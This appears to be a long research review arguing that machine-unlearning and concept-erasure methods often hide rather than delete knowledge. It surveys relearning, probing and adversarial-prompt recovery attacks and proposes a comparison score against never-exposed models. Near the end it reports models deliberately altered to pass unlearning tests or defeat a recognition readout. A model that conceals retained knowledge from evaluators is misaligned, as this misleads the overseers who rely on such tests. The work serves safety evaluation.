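The WMDP paper warns that using the benchmark alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". Thaker and colleagues nevertheless found several papers that evaluate unlearning only on WMDP.

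Tests can also make a model appear to retain knowledge it has lost, according to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined an attack that searches for a 100-token text to place before every WMDP biology question. The text raised accuracy to 53.9% when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only to 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. The text may even supply some of the answers, since it can hold about 1,500 bits and the right answers take up about 1,430. To check, the researchers trained a model on the test questions and used it to build such a text. That text raised the accuracy of the same model without the training from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can carry answers from a model that knows them, but not that the prompts in earlier studies did.

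The answer format also changed how the unlearning methods compared. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest text that would make the model give each correct answer, and counted the search as a success if that text was short enough. When the model only had to choose a letter, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When it had to write the answer, RMU lowered the rate in biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on WMDP and also concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning worked.

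Yoon and colleagues want tests to measure the abilities a model gained from the forgotten data, as well as whether it can reproduce that data. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and must then make the model unlearn them. If the model refuses those problems but keeps its improved reasoning, the data still influences it. A better test would give the model new problems and compare its results with those of a model that never saw the solutions. Yoon and colleagues also want tests of whether what was unlearned returns after, for example, harmless fine-tuning, again compared with a model that never saw the data. Some newer benchmarks test for this recovery. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports a recovery rate alongside the forget score, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) checks whether measures for models that handle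 images as well as text remain reliable after relearning.

### Rankings that change

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods even before anyone tries to recover the knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU. The table gives five of the results on a scale from 0 to 1. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference. The privacy score measures how closely a model matches one never exposed to the data under membership inference.

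| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Six of the eight methods scored higher on forgetting than the model that was never exposed to the material to be forgotten. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the forgetting, utility and privacy scores, so a single low value pulls it down sharply. Without the privacy score, gradient difference moves from last place to first, and the never-exposed model ranks below six of the methods. Developers often have only the forgetting and utility scores, because calculating the privacy score requires a never-exposed model.

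Relearning can also reverse the ranking of methods. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, RMU left less of the forgotten TOFU material in a model's outputs than the paper's own method, FRP. After relearning, however, RMU models regained 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP models of similar general ability. Relearning can also separate methods that had looked alike. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that most methods brought accuracy below 40%, close to the 35% or so expected from guessing. Five rounds of training on similar but different data raised accuracy to around 50% for most of them, while the paper's own method stayed below 40%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compares models with almost the same accuracy after unlearning, and those with the paper's added step consistently recovered less. The results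 in all three papers favour the papers' own methods, but each paper gives an example of a forget score that did not predict recovery.

Accounting for the knowledge left in a model's representations does not always change the ranking of unlearning methods much. When Lee, Kim and Jo added their measure of this knowledge to a ranking of eight methods on TOFU, NPO and SimNPO swapped second and third place, and the other six kept their places. NPO and SimNPO scored close together in both rankings, and the researchers do not conclude that SimNPO is the better method.

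Recovery tests do not give a single ranking of methods either. NPO and similar methods generally held up better when Fan and colleagues retrained on part of the forget set, but RMU and similar methods held up better against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. On TOFU, some apparent recovery may be new learning. Feng and colleagues took a model released before TOFU existed and fine-tuned it on questions about some of the benchmark's invented authors. The model improved on questions it had not seen, evidently because the invented authors share patterns that a model can learn.

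### What output tests are good for

Output tests need few resources, and researchers can put the same questions to every model, including one whose weights they cannot access. The tests also measure what users encounter. Bad results are informative too, and Thaker and colleagues exposed several failures using only ordinary questions. Output scores are even harder to interpret when models recognise an evaluation, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that claims about such recognition need explicit test conditions and scoring procedures.

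Some output measures are good at detecting knowledge that nobody has tried to hide. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on material that included the facts to be forgotten and 30 on similar material without them. The truth ratio had a 95% chance of ranking a random model from the first group above one from the second, but it was much less reliable for unlearned models. The researchers took unlearned models that had passed each measure, trained them on the forget set, and compared their gains with those of a never-exposed model. A score of 1 means that the unlearned models gained no faster. The truth ratio scored 0.43, so many models that had passed it still learned the facts faster than the never-exposed model. *Extraction strength*, which measures how little of an answer a model needs before it can complete the rest, scored 0.68.

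Output tests are misleading when researchers report the results as evidence of deletion. A fall in accuracy from 70% to 25% on WMDP supports only the claim that the model no longer answers those questions correctly in that format.

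## How fairness, privacy and AI safety research each found the same result

Between 2018 and 2026, researchers in several fields found that methods which seemed to remove information from a network had only hidden it. In August 2018, Elazar and Goldberg reported that a new classifier could recover race, gender and age from representations in which an adversarial classifier had failed to detect them. Gonen and Goldberg reported the same problem in word embeddings in 2019. By November of that year, privacy researchers had found it in image classifiers, using tests that others later applied to language models.

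### Forgetting in image classifiers

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits has to forget the digit 9, and its developer deletes the output for 9. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, use this example to point out that the network may still contain information about 9s. They count data as forgotten only if nothing that anyone computes from the weights can distinguish the edited network from one that never saw the data. For a computation f, which they call a *readout function*, the condition is

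KL(P(f(S(w)) | all data) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | retained data)) = 0

S is the edit to the weights w, and S₀ is an edit that does not depend on the forgotten data. The KL divergence is zero when the readout f has the same distribution after both edits. Golatkar and colleagues proved that no readout can have a larger divergence than the weights, so matching the distributions of the weights protects against every readout.

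Their simplest method adds random noise to each weight:

new weight = old weight + c × F^(−1/4) × noise

F measures how sensitive the network's predictions on the retained data are to that weight, and c sets the overall strength of the noise. A weight whose F is 10,000 times smaller gets ten times as much noise, so the noise mostly damages weights that have little effect on those predictions.

In one experiment, a network had to forget one of ten celebrities. After gradient ascent or deletion of the person's output, the network misclassified all of the forgotten photographs, as did a network retrained without them. After training on random labels, it misclassified 90%. The researchers then trained each network on the forgotten photographs again and counted how many passes through the data it took to relearn the person. Networks treated with gradient ascent, output deletion or random labels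 relearned quickly. Those treated with noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the photographs, but their error rate on the retained training photographs rose from zero to about 3%.

Comparison with the never-exposed network also showed that a 100% error rate on the forgotten images can be the wrong target. When the task was to forget only 100 photographs of one person, a network retrained without those photographs still recognised the person in about 85% of them, because it had been trained on other photographs of the same person. Random labels made networks unusually uncertain about the forgotten images, which could help an outsider identify which images had been forgotten.

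The guarantee from adding noise was much weaker than the relearning results. For a forgotten class of CIFAR-10 images, it limited the remaining information to at most about 458,000 nats, or 660,000 bits.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found much the same in image classifiers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, they report that many leading methods mainly break the match between a network's last layer and the features it receives. A linear probe on those features recovered nearly the original accuracy. Changing only the last layer reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to almost nothing, much as deleting an output had done in 2019.

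### From text to images and code

Researchers later found the same result in language models. In October 2022, Ippolito and colleagues showed that near-copies of memorised text pass a filter for exact copies. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 restored abilities that fine-tuning and preference training had hidden. In 2024, Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

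*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for image generators. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, while the text prompt guides each step towards a matching picture. The paper describes two ways to stop such a model from drawing, say, a church. *Guidance-based avoidance* steers the model away from churches when the prompt asks for one, but may leave it able to draw them. *Destruction-based removal* makes the model less likely to generate a church at all. The prompt still guides the model towards a church, but the model produces something similar instead.

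The researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly published model, targeting ten objects and three art styles. The table shows how often an automatic classifier recognised the targeted concept in the resulting images.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Picture begun by the original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
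| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

Every method looked successful with ordinary prompts. UCE and ESD-x, which change only how the text influences the picture, left the clearest traces of the concepts they were meant to erase. Gradient ascent left the fewest traces but did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

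Some of these tests may give the model part of the information they are meant to recover. An optimised input can carry information about the concept's appearance, and a picture begun by the original model may already contain the concept's outline. Extra noise adds no such information, but the researchers ran that test several times and kept the image closest to the concept. They also had no generator trained without the concept for comparison.

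Lu and colleagues later added a test that uses a separate classifier to steer the picture towards the erased concept. This test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests, and they concluded that most existing methods rely on avoidance. None of their tests trained the edited model further, so the low scores for gradient ascent do not show that it removed anything.

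The most recent case comes from code models. Software libraries replace old functions with new ones and mark the old ones as *deprecated*, but a model trained on older code keeps suggesting them. The 2026 study *Suppression is not Deletion* introduced CodeUnlearn-Bench, which has six kinds of test, from direct prompts to probes at every layer. The study tested four unlearning methods on models with about 7 billion parameters. At every stage of unlearning that the researchers checked, linear probes could distinguish deprecated from current code as well as in the original model.

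That alone is modest evidence, since Rathi and Radford's probes still recognised medical words in a model trained without them. The second result is stronger evidence. After a small amount of fine-tuning, models from two families again suggested deprecated functions for two libraries. Some of this may have been new learning rather than recovery, depending on how fast a model that had never seen those functions would learn them.

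Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, judged success by the models' output instead. They collected more than 7,000 cases in which a model had suggested a deprecated function in at least one of five attempts, then compared eight unlearning methods on three code models. Gradient difference had the best balance between stopping these suggestions and preserving other coding abilities. They also counted its fairly small internal changes in its favour, although one would expect small changes if the knowledge were still there.

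Their ranking is still useful to a programmer who only wants current code. A model that recognises old functions can also help to replace them. But Liu and colleagues describe their goal as removing the knowledge, and their tests cannot establish that it has been removed.

### Who knew about the earlier results

Several people carried ideas from one field to another. Yoav Goldberg co-wrote both of the early fairness papers. In 2020, Goldberg, Elazar and Gonen published INLP, the method that removes one linear direction after another, with Shauli Ravfogel and Michael Twiton. Ravfogel later co-wrote LEACE, as well as a 2024 study on detecting traces of unlearned knowledge in a model's parameters and a 2026 paper on a nonlinear erasure method. Stella Biderman co-wrote both LEACE and *Deep Ignorance*. Rohit Gandikota worked on erasure in both language models and image generators.

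The reference lists show weaker links:

- Gonen and Goldberg do not cite Elazar and Goldberg, although the two papers share an author.
- Golatkar and colleagues discuss related work on privacy, memorisation and lifelong learning, but not on fairness.
- Deeb and Roger credit Golatkar and colleagues with using relearning time, and cite Ravfogel's 2024 study, but no work on debiasing.
- Lu and colleagues cite neither Golatkar's paper nor the fairness research. The same is true of *Suppression or Deletion*, even though it also studies how image classifiers forget a class of CIFAR-10.
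- Samanta and colleagues discuss concept erasure and unlearning together. They cite hard debiasing and INLP, but not the 2018 and 2019 papers that recovered what earlier methods had hidden.

A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of a paper, especially in short papers with little room for references.

Advice on testing came from research on *adversarial robustness*, which studies inputs deliberately altered to fool a classifier. Many defences in that field passed their inventors' tests, then failed against attacks designed for them. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating such defences. Deeb and Roger say these guidelines inspired their own recommendations, which were to state whether a method should remove information or only make it harder to reach, test it against attempts at recovery, and release the models so that others can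 test them. Carlini also co-wrote the study of memorisation filters with Florian Tramèr, who later co-wrote an adversarial study of unlearning.

### Why it kept happening

Earlier work was probably harder to find because researchers used different terms. Elazar and Goldberg wrote about "leaked" and "guarded" attributes, Golatkar and colleagues about "scrubbing" weights, and researchers on image generators about "erasure". But the different terms explain only part of the problem. Gonen and Goldberg did not cite a paper that one of them had co-written, and *Suppression or Deletion* uses much the same terms as other work on forgetting in classifiers.

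The choice of test better explains why each method looked successful at first. Researchers often measured the quantity their method was built to change, such as the projection onto a gender direction, the accuracy of the adversary used in training, or accuracy on the forget set. Elazar and Goldberg criticised a 2018 paper on private text representations for reporting only its own adversary's accuracy, without training another classifier to check.

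Stronger tests can also take more work. Deeb and Roger describe theirs as demanding because it requires both fine-tuning, with a search over training settings, and facts that can't be inferred from one another. The extra work is a less convincing explanation for the earlier research, since Elazar and Goldberg's attacker was only a small classifier with one hidden layer.

### What the repetition cost and added

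The clearest cost is that researchers kept relying on measures that had already proved misleading. Gradient ascent passed an error test and failed a relearning test in 2019. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still ranked a closely related method first without a relearning test. Nobody has put a figure on the wasted effort, and some repetition was necessary, because a result in a small image classifier might not have held for a large language model. Several of the later studies also improved the tests:

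| Date | Study | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Elazar and Goldberg | A new classifier, trained after the adversary has finished |
| 2019 | Gonen and Goldberg | Recovery from similarities between words, without the gender direction |
| 2019 | Golatkar and colleagues | Relearning time, compared with a never-exposed network |
| 2022 | Ippolito and colleagues | A count of near-copies as well as exact ones |
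| 2024 | Deeb and Roger | Retraining on some facts and testing on others |
| 2025 | Lu and colleagues | Recovery through pictures and noise, without adversarial text |

Deeb and Roger's addition made Golatkar's idea practical for language models because it does not need a model that was never trained on the data in question. Such a model is easy to train only when the dataset is as small as one covering ten celebrities.

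### Whether this is one pattern

In each case, researchers tested for only part of what they wanted to remove, and a different test found some of the rest. The mechanisms differed. Hard debiasing left information about gender in the similarities between words, many image classifiers kept their features beneath a changed last layer, and some image generators avoided a concept they could still produce. The memorisation filter did not change the model, so it fits the pattern only as an example of a test that was too narrow.

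The evidence for suppression also varies in strength. Golatkar and colleagues compared how a network relearned forgotten data with how a network that had never seen the data learned it. Gonen and Goldberg had no embedding trained on text without stereotypes to use as a comparison. In *Suppression or Deletion*, even a classifier retrained without the forgotten class seemed to be suppressing that class.

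The fields also differ in what they try to remove, which affects how much complete removal harms a model's performance. A single record usually contributes little to a model. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a network without 100 of its photographs, its test error rose from 10.2% to 10.3%. A model can therefore remain useful after a few records are removed, and the difficulty is removing them without retraining.

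An attribute such as gender or dialect can overlap with the information a system needs. In the skewed tweets, for example, erasing race also destroyed much of the information about sentiment. In such cases, removing the attribute completely may make the system worse at its job, however good the method is.

Capabilities and broad concepts overlap with related ones. When *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested whether forgotten code could resurface, it included only models that had kept at least 60% of their original coding performance, which allows considerable damage. It may also be unclear what the target includes. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's related style.

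## Whether one test could separate hiding from removing

Most of these recovery experiments compare an edited model with either the original or a model that never had the material. Using both gives a scale. A researcher puts the same effort into recovering the knowledge from the original, the edited model and a never-exposed model, then scores all three on items that the recovery effort did not use:

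position = (E − N) / (O − N)

E, O and N are the scores of the edited, original and never-exposed models after the recovery effort. A result of 1 means the edited model yields as much as the original, and 0 means it yields no more than a model that never had the knowledge. For a habit or a feature, the score must also count false alarms, as Samanta and colleagues did, because otherwise a model that shows the habit everywhere would seem to have recovered it.

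*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) applies this formula to several measurements of small language models. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses a similar ratio that runs from 0 for the original to 1 for a retrained model, but it compares prediction errors without first trying to recover anything. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, E divided by O, leaves out the never-exposed model, so it counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original gets 70% of four-option questions right, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a position of about 0.8.

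### The birthdays stress test

Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the information was only hidden. They froze the second half of a language model's layers and trained the first half on invented people with random birth years, until the model got 98% of the years right. Then they froze the first half and used gradient difference on the second half to unlearn some of the birth years. The retain set contained other invented people's birth years, so hiding birth years in general would not succeed. Because the first half was frozen during unlearning, it kept whatever it had learned about the birth years being unlearned.

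Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. In a separate check, a model that had never seen any of these people reached at most 31.2% after retraining. Deeb and Roger did not calculate a position, but their figures give

(83 − 31.2) / (98 − 31.2) = 51.8 / 66.8 ≈ 0.78

Without the retraining, the edited model's 35% would have put it at 0.06, almost level with a model that never saw the data.

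The three figures were not all measured under the same conditions. The 98% is the original's accuracy before any retraining, and Deeb and Roger don't report its accuracy afterwards. This matters little, because the position would be 0.75 if retraining had raised the original to 100%, and 0.88 if it had lowered it to 90%. The 31.2% is the best result of a search, so it may be slightly too high. Replacing it with the 25% expected from guessing gives a position of 0.79.

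The gap between 0.78 and 1 probably comes from general damage to the second half of the network, since accuracy even on the birthdays that the model was supposed to keep was only 82% after the edit. The gap does not mean that 22% of the information was gone, because the first half of the network had not changed. A fair comparison therefore needs models with similar damage.

### Applying the comparison to each technique

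Published accuracies give the positions in the table, although the researchers did not calculate them.

| Technique | Recovery effort | Original | Edited | Reference | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing, gender in word embeddings | New nonlinear classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 50% (guessing) | 0.81 |
| Adversarial training, race in tweets (sentiment task) | New nonlinear classifier | 64.5% | 56.0% | 50% (guessing) | 0.41 |
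| Density matching, gender in biographies | Nonlinear probe | 99.4% | 55.9% | 53.5% (constant guess) | 0.05 |
| Unlearning, birthdays stress test | Retraining on other birthdays | 98% | 83% | 31.2% (never exposed) | 0.78 |

For concept erasure, the recovery effort is training a new nonlinear probe after the edit. The first three rows use guessing as the reference because nobody had trained the same system on text without the property. Guessing may be too low a reference. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to tell memorised texts from paraphrases. In a network with random weights, which had memorised nothing, the average effect was about three fifths as large as in the trained network. A probe therefore needs a control, such as the same probe on an untrained network or on random labels.

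Safety training is harder to place on the scale because its target is usually a habit. In the experiment with children's stories, every fine-tuned model was ahead of the never-exposed model after 30 steps of retraining. That puts them above 0, but how far above is unknown without a figure for the original model after the same retraining. For toxicity in GPT-2, the never-exposed figure is missing because no version of GPT-2 was trained without toxic text.

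An output filter fails trivially, with a position of exactly 1, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Data filtering has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues define a never-exposed model as one trained on perfectly filtered data, so a perfect filter has a position of 0 by definition. A real filter misses some text, and the only way to detect the effect of that text is to compare the resulting model with one trained on more strictly filtered data.

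The goal determines how strict the reference should be. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of listed examples, which it calls untraining, from removing a whole concept. The reference for untraining is a model trained without those examples, which may still know the concept from others. The reference for removing a concept is a model that never saw any example of it. An edited model could therefore score 0 against the first reference and well above 0 against the second.

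### Probes and relearning disagree

How much effort a test puts into recovering knowledge can matter more than which reference it uses. Kaleem first checked which measurements could detect knowledge that was certainly present, using 156 invented people, each with a birth city from a list of twelve, and two small models, GPT-2 Small and a Qwen3 model with 596 million parameters. Kaleem trained both models on 108 of the people, then made them forget 48. In some versions, unlearning could change only the upper layers, as in the birthdays stress test, so the lower layers still held the cities. Kaleem trained the never-exposed models only on the people to be retained.

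Kaleem compared each edited model with a never-exposed one by calculating how often a randomly chosen forgotten person scored higher in the edited model. A result of 0.5 means the measurement does not distinguish the models. For the deliberately suppressed versions, the models' answers gave 0.52 to 0.55, too close to 0.5 to be useful. Linear probes gave 0.81 to 0.91, and retraining on half of the forgotten people and measuring the gain on the other half gave 0.65 to 0.80.

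Both probes and retraining had thus detected hidden knowledge. But they gave opposite results when Kaleem used them on ordinary unlearning, which could change any layer (NPO) or a block of middle layers (RMU). These are the positions for Qwen3:

| Model | Position by linear probe | Position by gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately suppressed | 0.78 to 1.00 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| NPO | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
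| RMU | 0.00 | 3.2 |

The probe results indicated that NPO and RMU had removed the cities, but the retraining result contradicted this. The retraining result is stronger evidence, because nobody can infer one invented person's birthplace from another's, whereas a probe can miss facts that are in the weights but not in the representations.

But the evidence for NPO is weak. Its separation from the never-exposed model was only 0.58 to 0.61, with 48 people and a single never-exposed model, and NPO reliably met the limit on general damage only after Kaleem relaxed that limit. Positions above 1 also suggest a problem with the scale. Kaleem measured the gain in accuracy, but the original model already got almost every city right, so its accuracy could rise only slightly. O and N were therefore nearly equal, and dividing by their small difference gives unstable results. Using final accuracy, as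 in the birthdays calculation, avoids this problem.

The same disagreement appears in a larger model. In a version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, Dingeto's readout of internal recognition identified the right answer in 91% of cases before unlearning with RMU and 46% after. Deeb and Roger retrained what appears to be the same published unlearned model and regained most of its lost accuracy.

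Rupa and Andy found nearly the reverse in a tiny network that had memorised a secret. Four of five published unlearning methods stopped the network from reciting it, but a probe's accuracy stayed at 100% after all five. When they trained an edited network on the secret, the secret came back within one to three steps. They conclude that it had never been removed, but they did not run the same test on a network that had never been trained on the secret, which might also have learned it within a few steps. Fifty steps of training on background text without the secret did not bring it back. Its probability stayed below 0.3%, within the 1.6% limit for a network that started from random weights.

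The high probe score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe can easily recognise one known string. In a second version with nine secrets, Rupa and Andy tested the probe on texts it had not seen in training. They also trained the network to imitate one that had never memorised anything. The probability of reciting a secret fell from 98% to less than 0.01%, but the probe still scored 92.2%, compared with 100% before and at most 66.1% on the network being imitated. That is a position of 0.77 on the scale from 66.1% to 100%. However, detecting that a text is of the memorised kind, as the probe does, is different from being able to read the secret.

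A low probe score can mislead too. Rupa and Andy trained one model so that a probe got every label wrong. An auditor might record the 0% accuracy as erasure, but reversing the probe's answers makes every label right. Rupa and Andy therefore count an accuracy of 10% as 90%, and compare the result with what shuffled labels produce under the same rule.

### Positions below zero

In Kaleem's experiment, every unlearned model gave the right city a much lower probability than a model that had never been trained on information about the person. For RMU on Qwen3, the typical probability was about 2,400 times lower. Lacking the fact should not make a model avoid the right answer, so a probability far below the never-exposed model's is evidence of hiding.

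Part of the drop came from general damage, since NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had learned about. But the probabilities for the forgotten people fell significantly further in every case. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that had passed a probe-based comparison. These models gave forgotten facts a probability about 17 times lower than the never-learned level.

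This check is much easier to run than retraining because it needs only output probabilities and a model that was never exposed to the material. But a method can easily satisfy it without removing anything. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student would have scored close to 0 on this measure despite its head start in relearning Korean.

### Suppressed knowledge in the geometry of activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, test whether a model knows a concept without retraining the model or asking it to answer. They take the model's representation of a question about, say, Harry Potter and subtract its representation of the same question with the name replaced. The difference should reflect the concept rather than the question's wording. Across about a hundred questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the concept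 and scatter if it does not.

One of their measures splits the questions into ten batches, averages the differences in each batch and scales each average d to length 1:

scatter = average of ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖² over all pairs of batches

Scatter is 0 when all the averages point the same way. In all ten language models tested, it was lower for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors.

The measure can detect some knowledge that output tests miss. After gradient ascent on a Llama 3 model, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell to zero, but the scatter of its representations hardly changed. Across about 45 unlearned models, though, the geometry was only moderately related to how much knowledge came back, and the direction of the relationship depended on the recovery method. Models with more scatter recovered less knowledge when prompted with worked examples (a correlation of −0.51).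 Related measures of spread correlated positively with recovery through a search for adversarial text (about +0.45) and through steering the representations (about +0.48).

Peleg and colleagues suggest that a model needs one coherent direction to use examples, while dispersed representations are easier for a search to exploit, but they have not tested this explanation. None of their recovery methods involved retraining, so the experiment cannot show whether measuring geometry would detect the knowledge that Kaleem's probes missed. It is too early to call such measurements an attack-free substitute for recovery tests.

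### Where the comparison fails

Retraining on some facts recovers others only if the model hides them through a shared mechanism. The birthdays stress test was meant to make this recovery difficult, but retraining still worked. If a model hid each fact in a different part of the network, however, retraining would probably fail. The position would then be near 0, which suggests removal, even though every fact was intact. Training on the hidden facts themselves might expose them, but it would also teach them to a model that had lost them.

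Methods that slow down fine-tuning can make hidden knowledge look removed. The RepNoise model still held its facts, but Deeb and Roger might have given it a falsely low position if their search over training settings had been shorter. Severe damage can also produce a low position. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe models that performed badly on everything after repeated unlearning and did not recover with further training. They count permanent loss as the ideal only if the model's other abilities survive, so a position near 0 is weak evidence of successful removal unless those abilities are also checked.

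The opposite error, mistaking a model that learns quickly for one that still has the knowledge, is less of a problem for facts that nobody can guess. A model cannot work out a random birthday that appears nowhere in its training, however fast it learns.

Retraining a model to test for hidden knowledge can also teach it that knowledge. Xu and colleagues retrained models on the forget set itself. One method had lowered accuracy on that set from 78.9% to 71% or less, and retraining raised it to about 77%. Part of that increase may be new learning, which a never-exposed model would show as a higher N, but they had no such model because retraining from scratch was too expensive. Even with one, the test can't separate hiding from removing if N rises almost to O. This happened in *Suppression or Deletion*, where copied features restored the forgotten class even in a retrained classifier.

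Deeb and Roger's test does not cover skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others. Researchers can still compare how fast an edited model and a model never exposed to the skill learn it, but this measures the edited model's head start, not whether its weights still hold the old skill.

The test's result depends on the amount of retraining. With too little, a model that hides knowledge looks like one that never had it. With enough direct training, all three models learn the material and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. In the experiment with plot twists, two fine-tuned models started level with the never-exposed model and pulled ahead early, but had lost that lead by 3,000 steps. A single position is therefore hard to interpret without the amount of training. A curve over increasing amounts of training, with the best settings found separately for each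 model, would be more informative.

For the largest models, building a reference model that never saw the facts in question would require another pretraining run. If nobody could guess the facts, researchers can compare against chance accuracy instead, preferably after using invented facts to check that retraining does not itself teach the answers. Inserting invented facts into a large model would provide a reference without another pretraining run, but facts added late may behave differently from those learned in pretraining. When Rupa and Andy inserted a secret into a small pretrained model, a probe that recognised naturally memorised text did no better than guessing on the secret. Yang proves that a threshold for forgetting can be set without a never-exposed model for only some kinds of fact, and places TOFU's invented authors at the boundary.

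A faulty test is also harder to notice without a retrained model for reference. Gulati and Wunder examined a common privacy test, which checks whether a model treats deleted records differently from unseen ones. A score of 0.5 means it does not. On a collection of books, a model retrained without the deleted records scored 0.257, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion. The unseen books came from a different group than the deleted ones. With unseen books from the same group, the score was 0.523. On another dataset, where the retrained model passed the test, no version of the three unlearning methods they tried met all their criteria for forgetting and general ability.

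Even when a retrained model is a valid reference, comparing against it may not help if it looks like the original model. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports little separation between the two in one of its tests, although the deletion was exact.

### What a result can prove

The comparison can prove hiding. If retraining restores facts that nobody could guess, and the same retraining does not teach them to a never-exposed model, the edited model must still have held them before retraining. Its position only has to be further above 0 than chance and differences between training runs can explain, even if it is far from 1. For skills, a position above 0 proves that the edited model had a head start, which counts as suppression under the definition used here.

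The test cannot prove removal. A position of 0 means the recovery methods tried so far got nothing more from the edited model than from the never-exposed one, but another method might. The problem is worse when a model is deliberately built to evade tests. Yang altered models' outputs to make them look unlearned. In 12 of 45 cases, the models passed every test that runs the model without retraining it. Dingeto trained a model to defeat the recognition readout while keeping its abilities.

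A position of 0 is still useful evidence if the same tests have detected knowledge in models known to hide it and people other than the method's developers have tried to recover the knowledge. Because one successful recovery shows that the knowledge remains, even if every other attempt fails, developers should report the highest position from any valid test, not an average. For NPO in Kaleem's experiment, they would report the 0.70 to 0.84 from retraining rather than the 0.01 to 0.11 from probes.
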